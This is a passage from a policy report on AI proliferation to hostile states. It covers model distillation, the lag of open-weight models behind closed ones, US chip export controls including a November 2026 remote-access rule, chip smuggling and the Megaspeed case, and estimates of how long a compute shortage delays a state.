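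A law against distillation would work on the American side, by requiring developers, cloud platforms and resellers to check who their customers are. If only one company acts, distillers may move to another. Anthropic said its new safeguards had cut the data that distillers collected by around 90 to 99 percent, and anonymous sources told The Information that the Chinese companies then turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. IBTimes UK stresses that nobody has verified the Astra claims. If they are true, that is a reason to prefer a legal duty on every provider to a voluntary policy at one.

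Customer checks would still miss foreign developers who buy logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, a practice reported in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The surest protection is to keep a model off the market. Anthropic reported that the attacks it detected targeted its generally available models, according to Financial Express' *What is AI distillation*.

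### Downloading open weights

Downloading a model is the easiest route. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's open-weight Llama for military intelligence work, although Meta's licence forbade military use. A state that downloads a model still needs chips to run it, but not many. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each.

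The capability a state can get by downloading a model depends on how far open models trail the best closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI measured this gap for each day from January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. It took the best open model available that day and found the last date when no model, open or closed, was significantly better. The gap averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score strictly higher than the model it is catching up with.

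Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, was released in April 2026 and scored 151.6. It scored higher than GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier and scored 150.0, but lower than Gemini 3 Pro, which came out five months earlier and scored 153.5.

Epoch thinks its figure may understate the gap, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

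*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, looked at cyber capabilities alone and estimated that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI treats as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reached similar results for the leading open model at the time.

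| Measured by | Capability | Open models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | General index | January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Cyber | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |

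AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, so they don't show how much a model could help with biological weapons. It also declines to predict whether open models will match the jump in cyber skill that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Kimi K3 beat every American rival at front-end coding, but its results in a joint test by the British and American institutes suggest that matching that jump may take a while. It completed an average of 17 steps of a simulated network attack, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

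### The dispute over restricting open models

The first argument for restriction is that a developer cannot take back published weights. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer loses these options once the weights are public, and that anyone with the weights can often undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work even before anyone tampered with them. Holding back a dangerous model also gives defenders time to use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses.

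Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights can backfire. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and most countries cannot train a frontier model, so open weights are one of their few ways to run AI without depending on a foreign provider. If Western developers stop publishing weights, he expects users to move to informal channels and to suppliers outside Western rules, where nobody audits what they do. He adds that customers can strip the safeguards from closed models if the developer lets them train the models further on their own data (fine-tuning). He would rather build checks into the chips that run the models.

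Gomes's argument is strong for a ministry or a hospital in Brazil, which might otherwise have used a model under some supervision. It is weaker for Iran's military, which was never going to submit to an audit. Checks built into chips would not help much there either, unless the hostile state's own chips had them. But Gomes also says that no jurisdiction can contain open models by restricting them on its own, and this applies fully to hostile states.

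The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch estimates that training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took little more than half of that. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. It could fine Moonshot or keep a model off the EU market, but it could not stop people elsewhere from downloading the weights.

### If America guards its weights and China publishes

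If an American law made it practically impossible to steal weights from American developers, but Chinese companies kept publishing comparable models four to seven months later, Iran could wait and download a Chinese model instead of stealing an American one.

The law would still keep Iran four to seven months behind with each new generation of models, whereas without the law it might have caught up through theft. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, as in the faster estimates, the best American model could handle tasks two to three times as long as Iran's best could. How much that delay helps depends on the danger. Software companies can repair many of their products in six months. Six months would help against a biological weapon only if governments used the time, for example to make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

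The law would do less against China, which trains its own models. It would deny the Chinese military the best American systems for a few months at a time, which matters only if such a short lead can be decisive. Abiri doubts it can, and cites evidence that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months.

The example also assumes that Chinese companies would keep pace whatever American developers did. If they depend heavily on distillation, a law that required customer checks as well as weight security would slow them down, and Iran would wait longer for its download. If they depend on distillation only a little, the wait would stay at a few months. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has claimed that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He has also argued that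 the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

American law gives some protection against states that rely on other people's models, as long as no one beyond its reach publishes an equivalent model. Only the Chinese government can order Chinese developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai to keep a model private. It might have reason to, since anyone can download the weights they publish, including China's adversaries and any terrorist group with enough chips to run them.

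## Export controls on AI chips

A hostile state can ignore another country's AI law, but it needs thousands of AI chips to train a frontier model. Companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control nearly every step in making the best chips, and their governments can forbid them to sell to that state.

### Who makes the chips

Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of the AI chips on the market. AMD sells a competing line, and Google and Amazon design chips for their own data centres. None of these companies owns a factory for these chips, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always TSMC in Taiwan. Samsung and Intel are the only other firms with comparable factories.

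A foundry uses lithography machines to project the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use it. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. TSMC or a specialist packaging firm then joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

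China has companies at every stage of chip production, but it is weakest in lithography. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China, so SMIC, China's leading foundry, uses older machines and exposes each wafer several times to get fine patterns. This is slower and spoils more chips. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine, but the machine had not yet produced working chips.

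### How a licence rule works

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods that exporters need a licence to send to certain countries. Exporters must name the buyer and the purpose when they apply. Officials almost always refuse applications that fall under a presumption of denial, and they judge others case by case. BIS can also put a particular company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it goods that they could send to other companies in the same country without one.

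The US Bureau of Industry and Security claims authority over chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships to Malaysia, even if they never enter the United States. It does so under the foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign-made goods if they derive from American technology or if the factory relies on American equipment. TSMC complies because it needs American machines and American customers.

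The rules rate a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022, can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A training run might use 40 percent of that capacity, which gives the 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second used in the earlier worked example.

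Export controls don't require the hostile state's agreement because they apply to Nvidia and TSMC, which have a lot to lose by disobeying. An AI law such as California's applies to developers instead.

Export controls can also start much sooner. Congress exempted them from the usual requirements to consult the public and to wait before a rule takes effect. BIS relied on that exemption in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on the day of its publication. The rules that tightened the controls had these lags:

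| Rule | Made public | Start date | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip controls | 7 October 2022 | 21 October 2022 | 14 |
| Wider chip controls | 17 October 2023 | 17 November 2023 | 31 |
| Controls on high-bandwidth memory | 2 December 2024 | 2 December 2024, with some duties from 31 December | 0 |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 13 January 2025 | 15 May 2025, but never enforced | 122 |
| Remote-access rule | 15 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 4 |

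All of these controls except the Diffusion Rule took effect faster than California's law, the fastest of the AI laws compared earlier. But they limit only the flow of new chips, so a buyer can keep using the chips it already has until they wear out or fall too far behind newer models.

### The American rules from 2022 to early 2026

The October 2022 rules covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which exchanged data more slowly but were otherwise close to the chips it could no longer sell in China.

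The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap a year later. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the new rules replaced the data-exchange test with one based on performance density, roughly a chip's processing power per unit of area. They also extended licensing to 43 countries, to stop buyers from routing chips through third countries. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set a start date of 17 November, but on 23 October officials told Nvidia to apply the licence requirement to its data-centre chips immediately. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China. It had much less processing power than the H100 but fast memory, which made it better for running models than for training them.

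In December 2024, BIS added high-bandwidth memory to its export controls. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the aim as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry, a more modest goal than preventing China from having either.

The Biden administration's last rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required licences for chip exports to the whole world. Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) describes three groups of countries: eighteen allies could buy without limit, China and other countries under American arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial, and everyone else got a default national allocation of 790 million TPP (total processing performance), or about 50,000 H100s. The rule also put the first export controls on the weights of closed models. Companies had until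 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

The new administration then changed its policy on sales to China more than once. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, and by July it had agreed to grant such licences. In January 2026 it replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of the more powerful H200 from the United States to China. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 but more memory. American companies had been unable to sell the H100 to China since 2022.

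The H200 rule limits an exporter's shipments of a product to China to half of what it ships to American customers, and those shipments may not delay American orders. An American laboratory has to test each shipment, usually by sampling. The Chinese buyer has to screen anyone who will use the chips remotely. But half of American sales of a popular chip is still a large number, so how much the rule restricts China depends mainly on how many licences officials grant and how many chips Beijing lets its companies buy.

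### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Companies that can't buy AI chips may still be able to rent access to them. The October 2023 rules barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but they didn't expressly mention renting out computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, and that data centres there served Chinese customers over the internet. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026.

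The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced an interim final rule on 15 November. ("Super Intelligence" here means AI, since an executive order has changed the government's vocabulary.) The bureau's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), was to take effect on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that this happened on 19 November.

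Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know that it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, so a subsidiary in Singapore doesn't help. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100 or H200 chips. If one Chinese company rented all 750, it could complete the earlier example of a training run, 6 × 10²⁴ operations, in

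6 × 10²⁴ ÷ (750 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 230 days. That is close to the compute that Epoch estimates Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, so the allowance is too small for a competitive training schedule but large enough for plenty of experiments. The threshold applies to linked data centres together. A company could still rent smaller amounts from several operators that have no connection with one another. This would make it hard to train a single large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for running finished models or generating training data.

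The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an operator needs authorisation if it later starts providing restricted customers with computing power above the threshold. Operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS decides these applications case by case, so some of this business may continue. Recommendation systems like those used by online shops and social networks are exempt.

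Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS thinks chips are more likely to be diverted to someone other than the approved user. Shipments to companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter reports them. For other shipments, officials will consider how well the country enforces its own export controls and cooperates with BIS, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless they involve only preapproved entities.

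The same rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, including its export control on closed model weights. Companies therefore face one fewer restriction on sending their weights abroad, but the repeal makes little difference to the risk of spies stealing them.

The rule may not survive a challenge in court. BIS used to advise that export controls did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also asked Congress for a bill giving it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted it already had that power. BIS now maintains that the 2023 rules prohibited much of this business all along, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

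### How the chips leaked

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand there in 2024, with a median of 140,000. That would be enough for fourteen of the ten-thousand-chip clusters in the earlier example, although smugglers tend to deliver chips to many buyers in small lots. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese dealers had sold at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips in three months of 2025. These estimates rely on interviews, advertisements and incomplete trade records, and the range for 2024 is too wide to show whether smuggling was a minor source of chips for China or one of its main ones.

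Prosecutions are evidence of chip smuggling, though charges alone do not prove it. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration over alleged smuggling worth billions of dollars (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*).

The largest known leak may have been at the foundry. In 2024 investigators took apart a Huawei AI chip and found a processor that TSMC had made. TSMC had apparently been filling orders from another Chinese company, Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these processors. Huawei's later 910C chip uses two, so the processors would be enough for about a million chips if none were defective.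 BIS responded by requiring foundries to presume that advanced processors are for AI data centres unless they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule gives them fewer ways to show this.

### The Megaspeed affair

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, was an Nvidia partner whose total assets rose about 90-fold from late 2023 to 2024, to almost $3 billion, according to the Associated Press. American officials suspect that it helped Chinese companies get restricted Nvidia chips. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

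The Commerce Department began investigating the Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024 (The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026)). It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month. The Justice Department then took over the criminal inquiry. By mid-November 2026, neither department had disclosed any charges, and Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the suspected diversion remains unproven.

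Singapore had opened its own police investigation in February 2025 into whether servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia had gone on to another country, contrary to what the exporting companies had declared. According to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), the police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive, had committed an offence over the declarations. But they concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information about her role, so they warned her and barred her from returning. The ministry also complains that the American server maker Supermicro gave limited cooperation and that Washington did little to help, despite repeated requests.

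On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion, but Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that any took place. The next day, Singapore's prime minister said his country would continue to investigate, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

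The case became famous because of a reported relationship between Alice Huang and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board reinstated him less than two weeks later (*US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026)). Press reports say American intelligence suspected her of working for China. According to Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid Spy Allegations Involving Alice Huang* (2026), the Attorney General said the Justice Department had reached no conclusion on the allegation, which Beijing denies. Whether the allegation is true has little bearing on how many chips reached China.

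The effect of adding Megaspeed to the Entity List is disputed. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues that it will do almost nothing, because BIS left out a designation that extends a listing to foreign-made chips. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made, and that Megaspeed's licence applications now face a presumption of denial. If that is right, the omission mainly affects less powerful chips.

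BIS listed the company about two years into the investigation. Export controls can take effect within days but take years to enforce, and a company under suspicion may keep running the chips it has in the meantime.

### Have the controls slowed China?

Export controls partly explain why China's identifiable AI compute is only about a fifth of America's. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and they might have led by some margin without any controls.

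China's own factories have not filled the gap. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Huawei's output would provide about 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025, and only about 2 percent by 2027 because Nvidia was improving faster. Both men favoured or administered the controls, and their forecasts could be too low if SMIC has expanded faster than they expected. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, and the shortage of it makes a sudden jump in output harder.

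Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its late 2025 paper on the V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less computation in training. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said in January 2026 that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, whereas OpenAI could devote a huge amount to research. These statements are good evidence of a shortage, since Chinese executives gain little by telling Washington that its policy works. They might, however, exaggerate the shortage to get help from their own government.

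Chinese AI models trail American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch, which is a short lag for an industry with so much less compute. Critics take this as proof that the controls have failed. Supporters say there might be no lag at all without them, and there is no way to test this. Distillation and published research also let Chinese companies catch up without using as much compute, so their models' test scores are a poor measure of how many chips they have.

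A chip shortage limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many users it can serve more than it limits the quality of the laboratory's best model. The amount of AI a state can run might matter as much for decisive military power as the quality of its best model. Export controls could therefore reduce what the Chinese military can do with AI even if a Chinese model is only months behind.

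### The case against the controls

Critics argue that the controls speed up the self-sufficiency they are meant to prevent. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy Huawei chips because Nvidia's were better and came with mature software. Once it couldn't rely on Nvidia, it had to help Chinese suppliers improve. Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, reported more than forty times as much revenue in the first half of 2025 as a year earlier. If this continues, the United States could gain a few years' advantage but lose its leverage for good.

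Supporters reply that Beijing wanted its own chip industry anyway. It set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip controls, and in 2025 it discouraged its companies from buying the H20 even though Washington was willing to license it. They also argue that Chinese chipmakers lack machines and memory, which extra customers can't provide quickly. This reply is persuasive for the next few years but weaker over a decade, because money from those customers pays engineers who might eventually develop replacements for ASML's machines. The reply also suggests that controls on chip-making machines matter more than controls on chips, because a country that cannot make good chips has to keep importing them even if it wants to stop.

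The controls also reduce American companies' sales. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion on H20 inventory and commitments after the April 2025 licence requirement, and Jensen Huang said later that year that the company's share of China's market for advanced AI chips had dropped from 95 percent to zero. He argues that those sales would have paid for research and kept Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. But Nvidia has had more orders than it can fill, so chips it doesn't sell in China can usually go to other buyers. The H200 rule's conditions protect American customers from delays, which makes sense only if supply is tight.

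China can also retaliate. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which chip-making machines need, and in October 2025 it announced broad licensing requirements for them. The United States and China then each suspended some of their new controls for a year. A control that a president can trade away, or relax as the H200 rule did, protects less than its legal force suggests. Officials can tighten or loosen it within days.

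### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The relaxed policy for the H200 applies only to China and Macau. BIS still presumes it will deny licenses for Russia, Iran and North Korea. Exporters seeking to send H200s to China must list any remote users from those three countries, and the remote-access rule also covers companies from them.

None of the three countries can make anything like an advanced AI chip, so in principle the controls restrict them more than China. They also need fewer chips than China does. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers between April and August of that year to Russia, one of the most heavily sanctioned countries in the world. This model of server holds eight AI chips, so if every server was full, the shipments contained nearly 9,000 chips, almost as many as the cluster in the earlier example.

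North Korea is the only country from which China has also agreed to withhold AI hardware. A 2017 United Nations Security Council resolution bans exports of machinery and electrical equipment, including computers, to North Korea. But in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored those sanctions, so there is now less independent checking.

Export controls do little to stop any hostile state from running a downloaded model. Kimi K3 could fit on 35 chips, which is less than 5 percent of the remote-access threshold, and a smuggler could fit those chips into five servers.

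### Cooperation among suppliers

American controls work best when other supplier countries have matching rules. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own licences for advanced chip-making machines in 2023, but Chinese buyers still accounted for about two-fifths of ASML's machine sales in 2024, mostly of older models. SMIC uses machines of that older type to make Huawei's processors.

In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a partnership on the supply chain for AI, from minerals to data centres. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the early members, and a further declaration followed in November 2026. The partnership could help governments compare customer checks, share customs records and agree on which machines to restrict. But a declaration can't stop a shipment by itself, so each member would have to put those commitments into its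 own law.

Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, but its Ministry of Home Affairs says it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police can prosecute a trader who lies about where a server is going, and between February 2025 and July 2026 Singapore charged four people and four companies with fraud and other offences. If Singapore adopted the American restrictions as its own, prosecutors could prosecute the diversion of servers even when nobody had lied to a supplier.

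## How long a shortage of chips delays a state

Export controls usually leave a hostile state with some chips, but too few. The shortage delays the state without stopping it, because researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example from image recognition. Training a program to classify a standard set of photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Part of the saving came from cheaper chips, which export controls can withhold, and the rest came from better methods, which spread through papers, published code and people who change jobs.

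### A formula for the delay

Let *C* be the compute that a capability requires today, *B* the compute a state can put into one training run, and *g* the factor by which the requirement falls each year. After *t* years the capability requires *C*/*g*ᵗ. The state has to wait until that figure drops to *B*, which takes

*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln(*g*)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. A hostile state that could manage 10²⁵ FLOP, about what the ten thousand chips in the earlier example could do in a month, would have one-fiftieth of the compute it needed to match that training run.

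How long it must wait depends on *g*, and published estimates of *g* are far apart. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the usual source for a threefold fall each year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16 or 60, depending on how one averages the data. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian group whose researchers have proposed an international halt to the development of superintelligence.)

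| Yearly fall (*g*) | Source | Wait in years if *B* stays the same | Wait in years if *B* doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | just under 1 | 0.8 |

The last column uses 2*g* instead of *g* in the formula, because the state's compute rises while the requirement falls. A growing supply of chips shortens the wait most if methods improve slowly, by 1.4 years at *g* = 3 but by less than two months at *g* = 60.

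Each halving of the state's compute delays it by the same amount of time, whether it starts with a hundred thousand chips or a thousand. The delay is between seven and eight months at *g* = 3, under five months at *g* = 6 and two months at *g* = 60. Catching a smuggler who supplies a tenth of the state's chips would delay it by a few weeks at most. The controls have to cut the supply by a large factor to delay the state by years.

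Grok 4 may also be a misleading starting point. OpenAI released GPT-5 a month later, and it scored higher than Grok 4 on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. Yet Epoch's speculative estimate of GPT-5's training compute is about 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of Grok 4's. With that figure as *C*, the wait is 1.7 years at *g* = 3 and about one year at *g* = 6. The formula should start from the least compute anyone could have used to build a model this capable, and the first developer to build one may have used far more.

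### Why the estimates differ

The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, the text-prediction stage, and its data end in 2023. Since then, developers have made large gains through post-training, which teaches the pre-trained model to follow instructions and work through problems.

Ho and colleagues used later data, combining 38 benchmarks into one scale and placing 179 models on it. To estimate how much extra compute raises capability when methods stay the same, they compared larger and smaller models within three generations of Meta's Llama. Capability rose by 0.168 points for each one-unit rise in the logarithm of compute. Better methods and data added 0.297 points a year at the frontier, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This estimate depends heavily on which models are used. Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold fall,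 Llama 3.1 alone gives a twentyfold one, and the full range runs from 1 to 50.

MIRI's approach was more direct. The author took a series of scores on a benchmark index and measured how fast the least compute any model had needed to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. Some of these trends are based on only two or three models, and the estimated declines range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The author forecast a 20-fold decline a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate was between 2-fold and 200-fold.

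A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models need less training compute because they use more when they run. Both would make the compute needed for training seem to fall faster than it does. But the commenter agreed that 3 was too low. When asked to predict how far the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall in a year, the commenter said roughly 13-fold, close to the author's 20-fold.

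MIRI was also measuring something slightly different, namely how quickly others can match a level that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the level is achievable, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues left out models they knew were distilled, though they got similar results in an appendix that included them. If distillation explains much of the difference, the right value of *g* for a hostile state depends on its access to stronger models. A state that can query or download them would catch up at roughly the faster rates, and one without that access would take longer.

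Anson Ho, who led the work behind the sixfold estimate, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His rough best guess is a tenfold fall each year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. At his best guess, the state in the example would wait 1.7 years, and his range gives waits from one year to more than five.

### Whether small training runs gain as much

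The formula uses the same *g* for everyone. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) challenge this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern language model, swapped out its improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. They estimated that the total gain for small models, including improvements they hadn't tested, was less than a factor of 100, whereas earlier work had found a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Most of the difference came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of compute a developer has. One was the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from.

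A hundredfold gain over eleven years is about 1.5 times a year, and at that rate the state in the example would wait more than nine years. But the experiments used at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten million times less than this state has. Epoch AI calculates from the same research that the gain at 10²³ FLOP was about 2.2 times a year, which would mean a wait of almost five years. That rate leaves out most of the gains from better data and post-training. The finding therefore means slow progress for a university laboratory or a terrorist group, but it is less reassuring about a government with ten thousand chips.

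*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another reason for it. Developers may have found methods that suit large computers because they were buying larger computers. If so, a state short of chips would have a strong reason to look for methods that suit small computers, and past trends would understate what it might find.

### What 750 chips can do

The remote-access rule still lets a Chinese company rent about 750 H100 chips abroad. If they run for 100 days at 40 percent of capacity, they deliver

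750 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is roughly an eighth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Even at *g* = 3, an eightfold shortfall disappears in 1.9 years, so by early 2025 these 750 chips should have been enough to train a model as good as GPT-4.

This seems too cautious compared with real models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp followed that September and took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which 750 chips could deliver in five months. It scored 65.9 on the index that MIRI used, compared with 21.5 for GPT-4. In practice, DeepSeek needed more than 750 chips, because a developer runs many experiments before the final training run.

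### The leaders keep moving

While the state waits, its rivals improve too. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also benefits the developers with the largest budgets. These developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and can stay ahead while older capabilities spread.

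The compute used in the largest training runs has also grown, by about fivefold a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that growth continued, the leaders' largest runs would use more than 30 times as much compute as today's by the time the state matched Grok 4, which would take 2.2 years at *g* = 6.

How much being behind matters to the state depends on what it wants the model for. A model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if someone else has a better model. In a contest between two armies or two teams of hackers, being behind may mean losing. Pilz and colleagues note that even a small advantage in such contests can bring outsized rewards. But they warn that the leaders' advantage shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling, because the best model has little room to improve and the others catch up.

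A chip shortage can thus keep a hostile state behind the leaders in AI for as long as the shortage lasts and the leaders keep improving, but it cannot permanently prevent the state from reaching a given level of danger.

### The adaptation buffer

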